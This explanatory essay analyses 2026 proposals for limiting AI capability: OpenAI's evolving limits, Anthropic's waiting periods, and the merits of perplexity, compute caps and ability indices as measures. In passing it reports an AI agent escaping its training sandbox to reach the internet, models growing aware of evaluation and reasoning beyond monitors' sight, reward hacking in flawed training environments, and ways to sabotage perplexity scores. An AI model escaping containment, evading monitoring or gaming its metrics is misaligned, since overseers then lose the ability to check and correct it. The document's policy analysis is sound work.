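# Should AI developers accept a limit on how capable AI becomes, and what would a temporary limit mean?

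## What is a capability ceiling, and what has been proposed?

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short post of 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one of a small number of frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. The proposal raises the question of whether these companies should agree not to exceed some level of AI ability and, if so, whether that limit should be permanent or temporary.

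A capability ceiling is a level of AI capability that developers may not exceed while the limit is in force, whether they agreed on it among themselves or a government imposed it. The ceiling Altman and Brockman have in mind applies to superintelligence, a loosely used term that generally means AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

### Ceilings, pauses, speed limits and bans

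Many towns set a ceiling on the height of buildings, say six storeys. Builders may put up as many as they like, as quickly as they like, and the ceiling affects them only if they want a seventh storey.

A pause stops some kind of AI development for a time, whatever level of capability developers have reached. A speed limit, in the debate about AI, restricts how fast capability may grow but puts no level permanently off limits. A ban on particular uses does not limit capability at all; a law against designing biological weapons with AI, for example, would apply to weak and strong models alike.

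People mix these up easily, partly because a ceiling can turn into a speed limit without anyone changing its name. A little notation helps here. Write A(t) for the ability of the strongest model in existence in year t, on whatever scale, and L(t) for the limit. A ceiling is the requirement that

A(t) ≤ L(t)

for as long as the limit is in force. A speed limit has no L in it. It is the requirement that

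A(t + 1) − A(t) ≤ r

where r is the most that ability may grow in a year. Now suppose that the parties to a ceiling raise L by r every January, come what may. The leading developers will improve their models by about r a year, and the ceiling has become a speed limit in all but name. To prevent this, the parties need a release condition: something that developers must show, or that must happen, before anyone raises or removes the limit. With a release condition in place, L can stay where it is for twenty years if nobody meets it.

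So one thing to ask about any ceiling is whether it is a fixed limit, which stays at one level, or a moving limit, which people can raise or lower over time. Another is what the limit is measured against. An absolute limit sits on a scale of its own, like the weight limit on a bridge. A relative limit is a distance above human ability:

L(t) = H(t) + d

where H(t) is what people can do and d is the lead that AI may have over them. It is easy to miss one consequence of the relative version. The limit goes up whenever people become more able, even if nobody has learned anything new about making AI safe. A good deal then depends on whether a person with an AI assistant counts as a more able person. If so, each better assistant raises the limit for the next one, and the limit might never bind.

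Ceilings also differ in the stage at which they apply. Developers train a model, then use it inside the company, and may later release it to the public. Outsiders can check a limit on release fairly easily, since they can test the product. But a developer under a release limit could build a model far above that limit and use it in-house, including to design its successor. A limit on internal use would prevent that use, provided that someone can see what goes on inside the company. A limit on training comes earliest and is the most awkward to apply, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it.

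### What OpenAI proposed

The software developer Manton Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Altman and Brockman's first principle, which begins "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They add that the limits can change as confidence grows in techniques for safety, security and alignment, and as human capabilities grow. Both terms on the right-hand side of the last equation can therefore change, d as people come to trust the safeguards and H as people become more able. Both changes are reasons to raise the limit. Altman said more plainly in a statement on X that the limits "can increase over time", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

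Their second principle is a release condition. Before developers move past each successive capability threshold, they should have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place", a phrase the education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows the post's title. Together, the two principles would make developers stop at each threshold and continue only when they have shown that they can do so safely. The burden of proof falls on the developer, so if nobody can show whether continuing is safe, development stays at that threshold. Under the usual arrangement, a company may train what it likes unless someone can show that it is dangerous.

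The argument behind the first principle is unusual for an AI company. Most technical work on AI safety aims at alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend for it. Altman and Brockman write, in the passage that Reece quotes, that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They therefore do not assume that more ability will simply mean more help once researchers have solved alignment.

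They do not spell out the steps, but the reasoning is presumably this. To control a system, people must be able to notice when it is doing something they do not want, and then correct it. That requires following what it is doing, at least in outline. People cannot follow a system that is vastly beyond them, so they would be relying on its good intentions, whether or not its intentions are in fact good. A perfectly aligned system might want people to stay in charge and explain itself in terms they could grasp, but people would have no independent way to check the explanation, and nobody has a test that certifies perfect alignment. The argument does not show where the trouble starts, since "vastly" is compatible with a limit just above the best human experts and with one far higher.

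Altman and Brockman also say that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. They think every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. The statement clearly puts human control ahead of superintelligence if the two turn out to be incompatible, but how much it binds OpenAI is a separate question.

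OpenAI describes it as "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and the post does not name a level of capability at which the company would stop. Altman and Brockman justify both continued building and limits with the same core belief, that AI should empower people and leave them in control. They credit competition between companies with driving progress, giving people choice and keeping power from concentrating in a few hands. They also accept that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

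The post does suggest how to choose the first threshold. The reporter Ana Maria Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two executives want it to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The technical term is monitorability, which means how well people can tell what a model is doing and why from its reasoning, actions or internal workings. This fits the argument about control rather well, since people stop noticing what models are doing when monitorability is lost. It also means that intelligence alone would not determine the first limit. If two models did equally well on every test of ability, but one reasoned in plain English and the other in a form that nobody could read, only the first would be acceptable. And although the two principles describe limits going up, a threshold set this way could also come down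 if developers found a training method that made models harder to read but no smarter.

OpenAI supports tracking AI progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposing it as a metric to "inform shared safety standards".

Altman and Brockman want the rules to be shared because a cautious company that acts alone may fall behind. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reached the internet. They say the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

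The proposal has large gaps. As Constantin observes, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to a company that did not. They also give no timetable. They say society must decide the largest question, which is how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

Downes concludes that the proposal is "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That conclusion is slightly premature. A moving limit could hold developers back for decades or not at all, depending on what its release condition counts as "sufficient" and who judges whether it has been met. Altman and Brockman have not yet specified either, so the text fits Downes's reading and a far stricter one about equally well.

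### What Amodei proposed on the same day

A few hours earlier, Dario Amodei (2026) had outlined a different kind of rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's closest rival. His essay sketches a possible federal law in five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI.

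In recursive self-improvement, each new model helps to design a better one, and each round may take less time than the one before. If people are no longer involved at all, AI capability could grow much faster than anyone can study it. To address this, Amodei proposes a waiting period during which a company may not use its newest frontier model to improve the next. He suggests about 60 to 90 days for the industry, while Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day period.

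The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between those figures to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei admits that 14 days is much shorter than the period he recommends. In a passage that Reece quotes, he argues that even a short delay prevents "the tightest version" of the loop, in which a new model starts work on its successor at once, and gives human researchers more time to study the model first. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer.

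A wait of this kind would limit how many rounds of improvement fit in a year. In the extreme case, where a new model could design and train its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Suppose instead, for illustration, that each round takes 120 days of work before any wait. There would then be about three rounds a year without a wait, 2.7 with a 14-day wait, and 1.7 with a 90-day wait. So a short wait slows a company only slightly while rounds are slow, and has more effect as they get faster, which is when Amodei wants it to constrain development.

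The 14-day wait has two weaknesses. It limits the number of rounds but not how much ability each round adds, so it limits speed only indirectly. A company could in principle make an enormous jump in a single round without breaking any rule. The wait also applies only to the newest model, so the company's researchers and all its older models can keep working on the next generation.

Anthropic has also taken steps that affect training, internal use and release. It has delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.) Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Constantin quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial"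 when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait applies to internal use. Constantin also reports that Anthropic is holding back the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that catch attempts at misuse.

None of these steps is a ceiling, because none commits Anthropic to staying below a set level of capability. A six-week stop to pretraining does look like a pause, although Amodei writes in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", by which he evidently means a general halt. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

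As Reece summarizes the contrast between the two companies, Amodei is worried about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are worried about how much smarter than people it should get. The underlying disagreement is about whether good engineering and enough time can make AI safe at any level of ability. If they can, a speed limit is enough because it provides that time, and a ceiling would only sacrifice benefits. But if no amount of care would leave people in control above some level, a speed limit only delays the bad outcome, and developers need a ceiling, at least until they learn how to raise it.

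Amodei writes as though the first supposition were true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Amodei has to take this position because it is the only way to justify building frontier AI to set a good example. Altman and Brockman's remark about perfectly aligned AI is a reason to take the second supposition seriously, though they do not claim to know that it is true.

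A developer could accept both kinds of rule without contradiction, because a speed limit would govern how soon its models reached the ceiling and a release condition would govern what happened next.

### Earlier proposals

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, put forward two rules that resemble current proposals. Under the first, a speed limit, the leading developers might agree to hold the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. Under the second, any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deploy their models.

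A developer who crossed that threshold would be inspected but could continue if the inspectors were satisfied, so the threshold was not a ceiling. Companies and open-source projects below it would need no licences or audits. The three authors used "superintelligence" in a stronger sense than usual, to mean systems dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), the common name for AI that can match people across most kinds of work. They argued against trying to prevent superintelligence outright, because they thought stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work.

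Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had suggested that the most advanced projects agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. It also called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run.

The post of November 2026 is bolder than these about limits but vaguer about who would check them. Altman and Brockman now say that there should be a limit on how far AI exceeds people, where in 2023 they asked for supervision and a steady pace. They do not name a body to do the checking, though in 2023 they proposed one, with an existing model to copy and a list of powers. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence had already gone further in October 2025, calling for a prohibition until certain conditions hold.

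In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

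OpenAI's leaders were moving toward a similar position. Pachocki wrote that month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Scientist Warns AI Could Outpace Human Control, Calls for Slowdowns*. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become more common until the companies had shared standards. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt such standards, and by early November he was saying publicly that humans must not surrender control to advanced systems, according to Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future*.

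### How capable AI is in December 2026

In their May 2023 note, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. A limit on superintelligence seemed a distant concern then, but three and a half years later it no longer does.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* provides a useful baseline from November 2025. It described software systems that had gone in a few years from doing tasks that take a person a few seconds to doing tasks that take more than an hour. OpenAI expected that they would soon do tasks that take days or weeks. It also judged AI to be closer to 80% than to 20% of the way to being an AI researcher.

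In June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models produced most of the code at major AI companies, though four years earlier they could barely write one coherent line. He saw similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics, finance and law. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes models that operate computers, work with people and with each other, and carry out research projects. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

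The development most relevant to capability ceilings is the use of AI to build AI. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. In a securities filing the same month, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. It based this judgment on what it expects from coming models. Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but that they could become capable of it "in the near future".

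## Can "how smart" be measured well enough to set a limit?

Any limit on ability, whether on its level or on how fast it grows, needs a number that developers can use to check how close their models are to the limit. OpenAI's candidate is the logarithm of perplexity, the average error a model makes when it predicts the next piece of unseen text. A lower value means better predictions.

### How log-perplexity works

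A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every point in a text it gives a probability to each token that might come next. To score it, a developer takes a text that the model has not seen, notes the probability it gave to each token that did come next, and averages the errors:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token number i based on the tokens before it. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes each token's error zero or more. The error is zero when the model gave the token a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability falls. If a model gave four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, the errors are 0.69, 0.11, 2.30 and 0.92. They add up to 4.02, so their average, the log-perplexity, is about 1.0. Researchers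 also call this average the pretraining loss, because pretraining consists of reducing it.

It is not obvious that guessing the next token has much to do with intelligence. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, points out that predicting text well is mathematically the same task as compressing it well. He thinks most other techniques in AI only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. His reasoning is presumably that a model can guess the next line of a program much better if it has worked out what the program is for.

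### OpenAI's scores and the proposed limits

Pachocki published the scores of 13 models on the same set of OpenAI's internal code. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, pairs the main scores with the abilities Pachocki associates with them. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully write out its reasoning step by step, a technique called chain of thought. Current models, at under 0.8, brought large jumps in cybersecurity and mathematics. Soon after OpenAI's staff switched to a newer model, which scores about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematics problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread.

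With the logarithm undone, a score of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of 37%, as a geometric average, and a score of 0.76 means 47%. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that very little of that improvement came between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the scores have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

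Pachocki, who recommends the scale, expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, where the average probability reaches 50%. He adds that he does not know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point more harshly, saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The series gives some reason to think that lower scores bring new abilities, but people matched abilities to scores only afterwards, so a limit at 0.70 would rest on a guess about which abilities appear above and below it.

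The score also has a floor above zero, because part of any text is unpredictable in principle, such as a programmer's whimsical choice of a variable name. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows where the floor is. If it is 0.60, a model at 0.76 has 0.16 of avoidable error left, and getting to 0.68 removes half of that. If the floor is 0.30, the same step removes only about a sixth. Steps of the same size on the scale may therefore reflect very different gains in ability.

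Pachocki proposes a set of "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. A new limit and a new milestone would follow. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should sit or when it should start. Pachocki expects something to happen in the window from 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not propose that window as a ceiling.

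### Why two companies' scores do not compare

The formula divides by N, the number of tokens, and each company decides how to cut text into tokens. Suppose two companies test their models on the same page. The first company's software cuts the page into 130 tokens, and its model has an average error of 0.80 per token. The second company's software cuts it into 160 smaller tokens, and its model has an average error of 0.65 per token.

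130 × 0.80 = 104

160 × 0.65 = 104

The two models make the same total error on the page, so they predict it equally well. But a common limit of 0.70 per token would stop the second company while the first was still well within it.

The real situation is similar. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an uncorrected comparison would put Anthropic's models much nearer to any fixed limit. Several people at OpenAI replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the adjustment, which only requires dividing the total error by the number of characters or bytes in the text, since that number does not depend on how a model splits the text into tokens. If the page has 520 characters, both models score 0.20 per character. Davidmanheim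 objects more to rivals having to explain why a shared rule needs correcting before it is fair to them. Don't Worry About the Vase raises a related worry about OpenAI's own series, since the company changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

Getting companies to use the same text would be harder. OpenAI measured on its private code, which it can hardly share with Anthropic. A score on code also may not carry over to medicine or diplomacy. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma that measures perplexity separately in 546 domains of English and code, rather than assume that results on one kind of text extend to others. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that OpenAI's curve may look steeper than it should because recent models train more heavily on code. The remedy would be a varied set of texts that an outside body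 keeps secret and replaces regularly, so that nobody can train on them. The industry could agree on such a standard, but somebody has to set it up.

### Ability that perplexity leaves out

After pretraining, developers train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives a reward when it does well. They also teach it to reason at length before answering. This post-training can make the model far more capable, but perplexity doesn't reflect the gain because it describes the pretrained model.

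Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December with figures that illustrate this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the index scores, and *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives the corresponding losses.

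| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 but not o3, which is more capable by 12 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, rising from 130 to 140 on the index with almost no change in loss.

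Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would remain if developers froze perplexity and carried on with everything else. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the log-perplexity of the pretrained model underneath each, corrected for differences in tokens, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on a public index of ability from its perplexity and release date. The coefficient on the date, which estimates how much models improve each year at the same perplexity, was 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so progress at fixed perplexity ran at 52% of the full pace, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

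The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and the answer hardly changes when Ivanov measures perplexity on web pages or a mixture of texts instead of code. This weakens Ord's worry somewhat, at least for open-weight models. But 19 models is a small sample, and Ivanov acknowledges that the result may not hold for the leading closed models. A bigger problem is that he studied companies that were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would move their best people and most of their chips into post-training, and progress there would probably speed up. This is why he says that a cap on perplexity could *at most* halve the pace of progress.

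If Ivanov is even roughly right, a fixed limit on perplexity would slow the growth of capability but not cap it. Capability would keep rising for as long as post-training kept yielding improvements, perhaps at half the old speed or more, and nobody would have chosen that rate.

### Cheating, side effects and the case for a bad measure

Kaplan's other two objections concern what companies would do once a limit was in force. One is that they could easily make a model's score worse without making the model worse. Ivanov gives an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. A subtler change would also work. Suppose a company makes a model with a true score of 0.63 assign a probability of one in a million to the correct answer on one token in every hundred. Each of those tokens then scores 13.8, and the average rises to about 0.76, which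 puts the model back on the safe side of Pachocki's window.

Something similar can happen without any intent to cheat, because confident mistakes make a model's perplexity score much worse. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate of two models does not always get the better score. If a model becomes more confident without a large enough gain in accuracy, its score gets worse even if it gets more answers right.

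Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, though he accepts that deliberate sabotage is easy. An inspector with access to the pretrained model could catch crude sabotage by looking at errors token by token. I would not want to rely on a company's own figure, but an outsider's measurement might be useful.

The remaining objection is that a limit covering only pretraining could undermine its aim of keeping AI controllable, because companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. A model trained on rewards may learn to score well without doing what people wanted. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

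Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also published Anthropic's loss curve, which goes back to the first Claude in 2023. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher ability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. So loss and ability scores do often move together. Kaplan wants developers to also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

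The best argument for using perplexity anyway is that it comes early. Developers can read it off before post-training, when stopping is still fairly cheap, and it does not wear out as exams do. It may also be a useful warning about monitoring in particular: models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it down, as Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*

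How accurate the measure must be depends on what happens when a model exceeds the limit. If outside inspectors then run better tests, a mistaken reading wastes a few weeks of their time. If development has to stop, a mistaken reading either halts work on a harmless model or lets work on a dangerous one continue. Perplexity looks accurate enough to trigger an inspection but, on present evidence, not to decide whether development should stop.

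### Counting computing power

Regulators could instead limit the computing power used to train and run a model. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. A training cap is appealing because people can calculate a model's total in advance from the number of chips and how long they will run. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach Aguirre's training cap. That many chips also fill large buildings and draw a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to inspect.

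Better methods let developers do more with each operation. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and 机器之心 reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. Aguirre's cap would have allowed all of these models, since it is at least ten times what any of them used. Governments could lower the cap, but they would have to keep lowering it as methods improved, and they would need another measure to decide by how much. A METR staff member who writes as Tenobrus prefers perplexity to computing power alone for this reason.

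Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, takes the opposite view. He wants to slow AI research itself, because a company that only refrains from training a forbidden model will keep improving its methods for training one later. He prefers to do this by capping computing power. That is a reasonable case for rationing chips, but it supports a limit on the pace of research, not on capability. Nobody can tell from a cap on operations how capable the resulting model is.

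### Exams and indices

Testing a model after all its training is the obvious way to measure its capability, but no single test stays useful for long. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%, according to Understanding AI. A limit of 95% on MMLU would therefore have allowed such a model no matter how capable it was.

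Indices avoid this problem by combining many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ivanov used, estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, chosen so that the gap between them predicts how well the model does on the test. Researchers can add harder tests as old ones become too easy and still place every model on one scale. Because the index measures finished models, it includes the gains from post-training that perplexity leaves out.

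The index is rather imprecise, though. In the figures behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 (range 149.0 to 157.0) and Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 (range 151.5 to 158.4). If the limit were 153, nobody could be confident which side of it either model was on. The ranges are 7 or 8 points wide, and Epoch puts progress at the frontier at 16.6 points a year, so the uncertainty amounts to about five months of progress. The leading companies are often closer together than that. Anthropic has its own version of the index, built mostly on private tests, and its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

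METR instead rates a model by the length of the software tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take people. This scale looks promising for a limit relative to people because its unit is human work, but the unit is uneven. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

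*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time for task length changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the task lengths themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model that METR places at 100 hours might therefore belong at 43 or at 230. This matters for the choice between a speed limit, which depends on the trend, and a ceiling, which depends on the level, because researchers can measure only the trend fairly well.

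### Testing for particular dangers

A developer could test for the abilities that people fear instead of measuring general ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how this works for biological weapons. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without, and measure how much the help raises their success rate. Several companies have published frameworks that name such abilities in advance and the safeguards they would require.

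An advantage of these tests is that they look for specific dangers. If a model demonstrably helps amateurs make a pathogen, nobody has to argue over whether 0.70 is dangerous. But testers can only look for dangers they have thought of, and Pachocki predicts that the new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 may be ones nobody is testing for. He also expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, which would make a good result less reassuring. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has warned that commitments of this kind rely on accurate evaluations and that the science of evaluation is not on track to supply them.

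### Smarter than which people?

Altman and Brockman want limits on how smart AI becomes *relative to people*, but most of these scales don't include human scores. Perplexity is useless for this comparison because, by that measure, AI was already superhuman before ChatGPT existed. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at guessing the next token than even quite small language models.

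Even with a better scale, a limit defined relative to human ability has to specify which humans. Current models are already far above one ordinary adult in most academic subjects. The best expert in each field is a more demanding reference, but no single person is the best in every field. Someone who matched the best mathematician, the best surgeon and the best trial lawyer would already be superhuman by any normal standard. Humanity as a whole is a higher reference still, because people can divide up work that no individual could do alone, such as designing and building a modern computer chip from raw materials. An AI could therefore outclass every living person and remain well below humanity as a whole.

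The reason for the limit should decide which people a model is compared with. Altman and Brockman worry about systems that people can no longer understand or control, so the relevant people are those who check the models, using whatever tools they have. Those tools will include AI, so there is again a danger that each better assistant raises the limit for the next. One fix is to count only help from models that have already passed inspection. The limit would then be how far a new model may be ahead of people using the last approved one. It could still rise a long way, but a model would have to pass inspection before each increase.

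AI's uneven ability is a problem for any of these readings. Cornelißen mentions a benchmark called SWE-CoWork, published in the same month as Pachocki's essay, on which the best coding agents passed nearly two-thirds of the individual checks but fully completed only 8 of 101 tasks. Meanwhile, other models were solving mathematics problems that no one had been able to solve. A model could be 40 points above the best expert in mathematics, 10 below in managing a long project and 30 below in handling an unfamiliar office. On average it would be level with the experts, so a limit on the average would allow it, even if the 40-point lead were in designing cyberattacks instead. A limit that applied in every field separately would forbid it, but would also forbid a pocket calculator, which is better than any person at arithmetic. The sensible course is to list the fields in which a large lead would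 threaten human control, such as hacking, persuasion and AI research, and to set a limit in each, which would turn the general limit on "how smart" into a set of tests for dangerous abilities.

Copies of a model are at least as hard to account for. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans do, much as humans think better than chimpanzees. Perplexity and ability indices are meant to measure something like quality, one model at a time.

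Suppose a model comfortably under the limit is about as good as a competent engineer, and a developer runs a thousand copies of it. If each copy works ten times as fast as a person, and works all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, together they would do as much work as 42,000 full-time engineers. Perplexity and scores on exams taken by a single copy would be the same whether the developer ran one copy or a thousand.

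The argument for the limit was about control, and no human team could read what these copies produce in a week, even if every line were clear. The copies may still achieve less than their number suggests, because large organisations waste much of their effort on coordination and some problems may need one Einstein rather than 42,000 competent engineers. But Bostrom thought that any one of his three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two. A thousand permitted copies might do most of the research needed for a forbidden model, leaving the developer only to train it.

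A rule against this would have to cover how much AI a developer runs as well as how good each model is. Of the measures above, only Aguirre's cap on operations per second would count the extra copies. If one copy needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand copies reach his limit exactly, provided the law treats cooperating copies as a single system.

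## Is there a level of intelligence AI should not exceed?

Even a perfect measure of ability would not tell anyone where to stop. A ceiling makes sense only if some level of ability is too high, and the main reason to think so is the argument from control behind Altman and Brockman's call for limits. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People should keep control of their own future.
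2. To control an AI system, people must understand it well enough to notice its errors and correct them.
3. If AI is far enough ahead of people, they cannot understand it that well, even if it means well.
4. Nothing else can do the job that this understanding does.
5. So there is some gap in ability between AI and people that developers should not exceed.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it does not establish how wide the gap may be. All four premises are open to doubt.

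One argument for a limit is that people should keep control. O’Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, replies that they have already lost much of it. Programmers are free to refuse AI tools, he writes, but those who do will lose their jobs because colleagues who use the tools will outperform them, so software already determines what gets rewarded. He has a point about individuals, most of whom have never had much say over the labour market. But a legislature can still tax, restrict or ban those tools. The argument for keeping control is about this collective ability to change course, and people still have a good deal of it.

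### Can people control what they do not understand?

Everyday life seems full of counterexamples to the second premise. The head of a hospital cannot follow what a neurosurgeon does, yet she decides which surgeons to hire, what to pay them and when to dismiss them. She looks at how many patients recover, asks other surgeons what they think, and relies on licensing boards and courts to deal with the worst cases.

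She manages without understanding surgery because she can spot a bad surgeon without relying on the surgeon's own account. So the premise is too strong. Control requires an independent way to notice errors early enough to act on them.

A very advanced AI's work could be hard to check because independent second opinions may be unavailable and mistakes may surface too late. Second opinions would have to come from other AI systems, which may share the same flaw if developers trained them in similar ways. A botched operation usually comes to light within months, but a flaw in an AI's plan for the financial system might take twenty years to appear. Because timing matters, Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use the word "control" only for what people do beforehand or in real time. By that definition, a board that learns of a disaster from the annual report did not control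 what happened, even if it was supervising the company in some sense.

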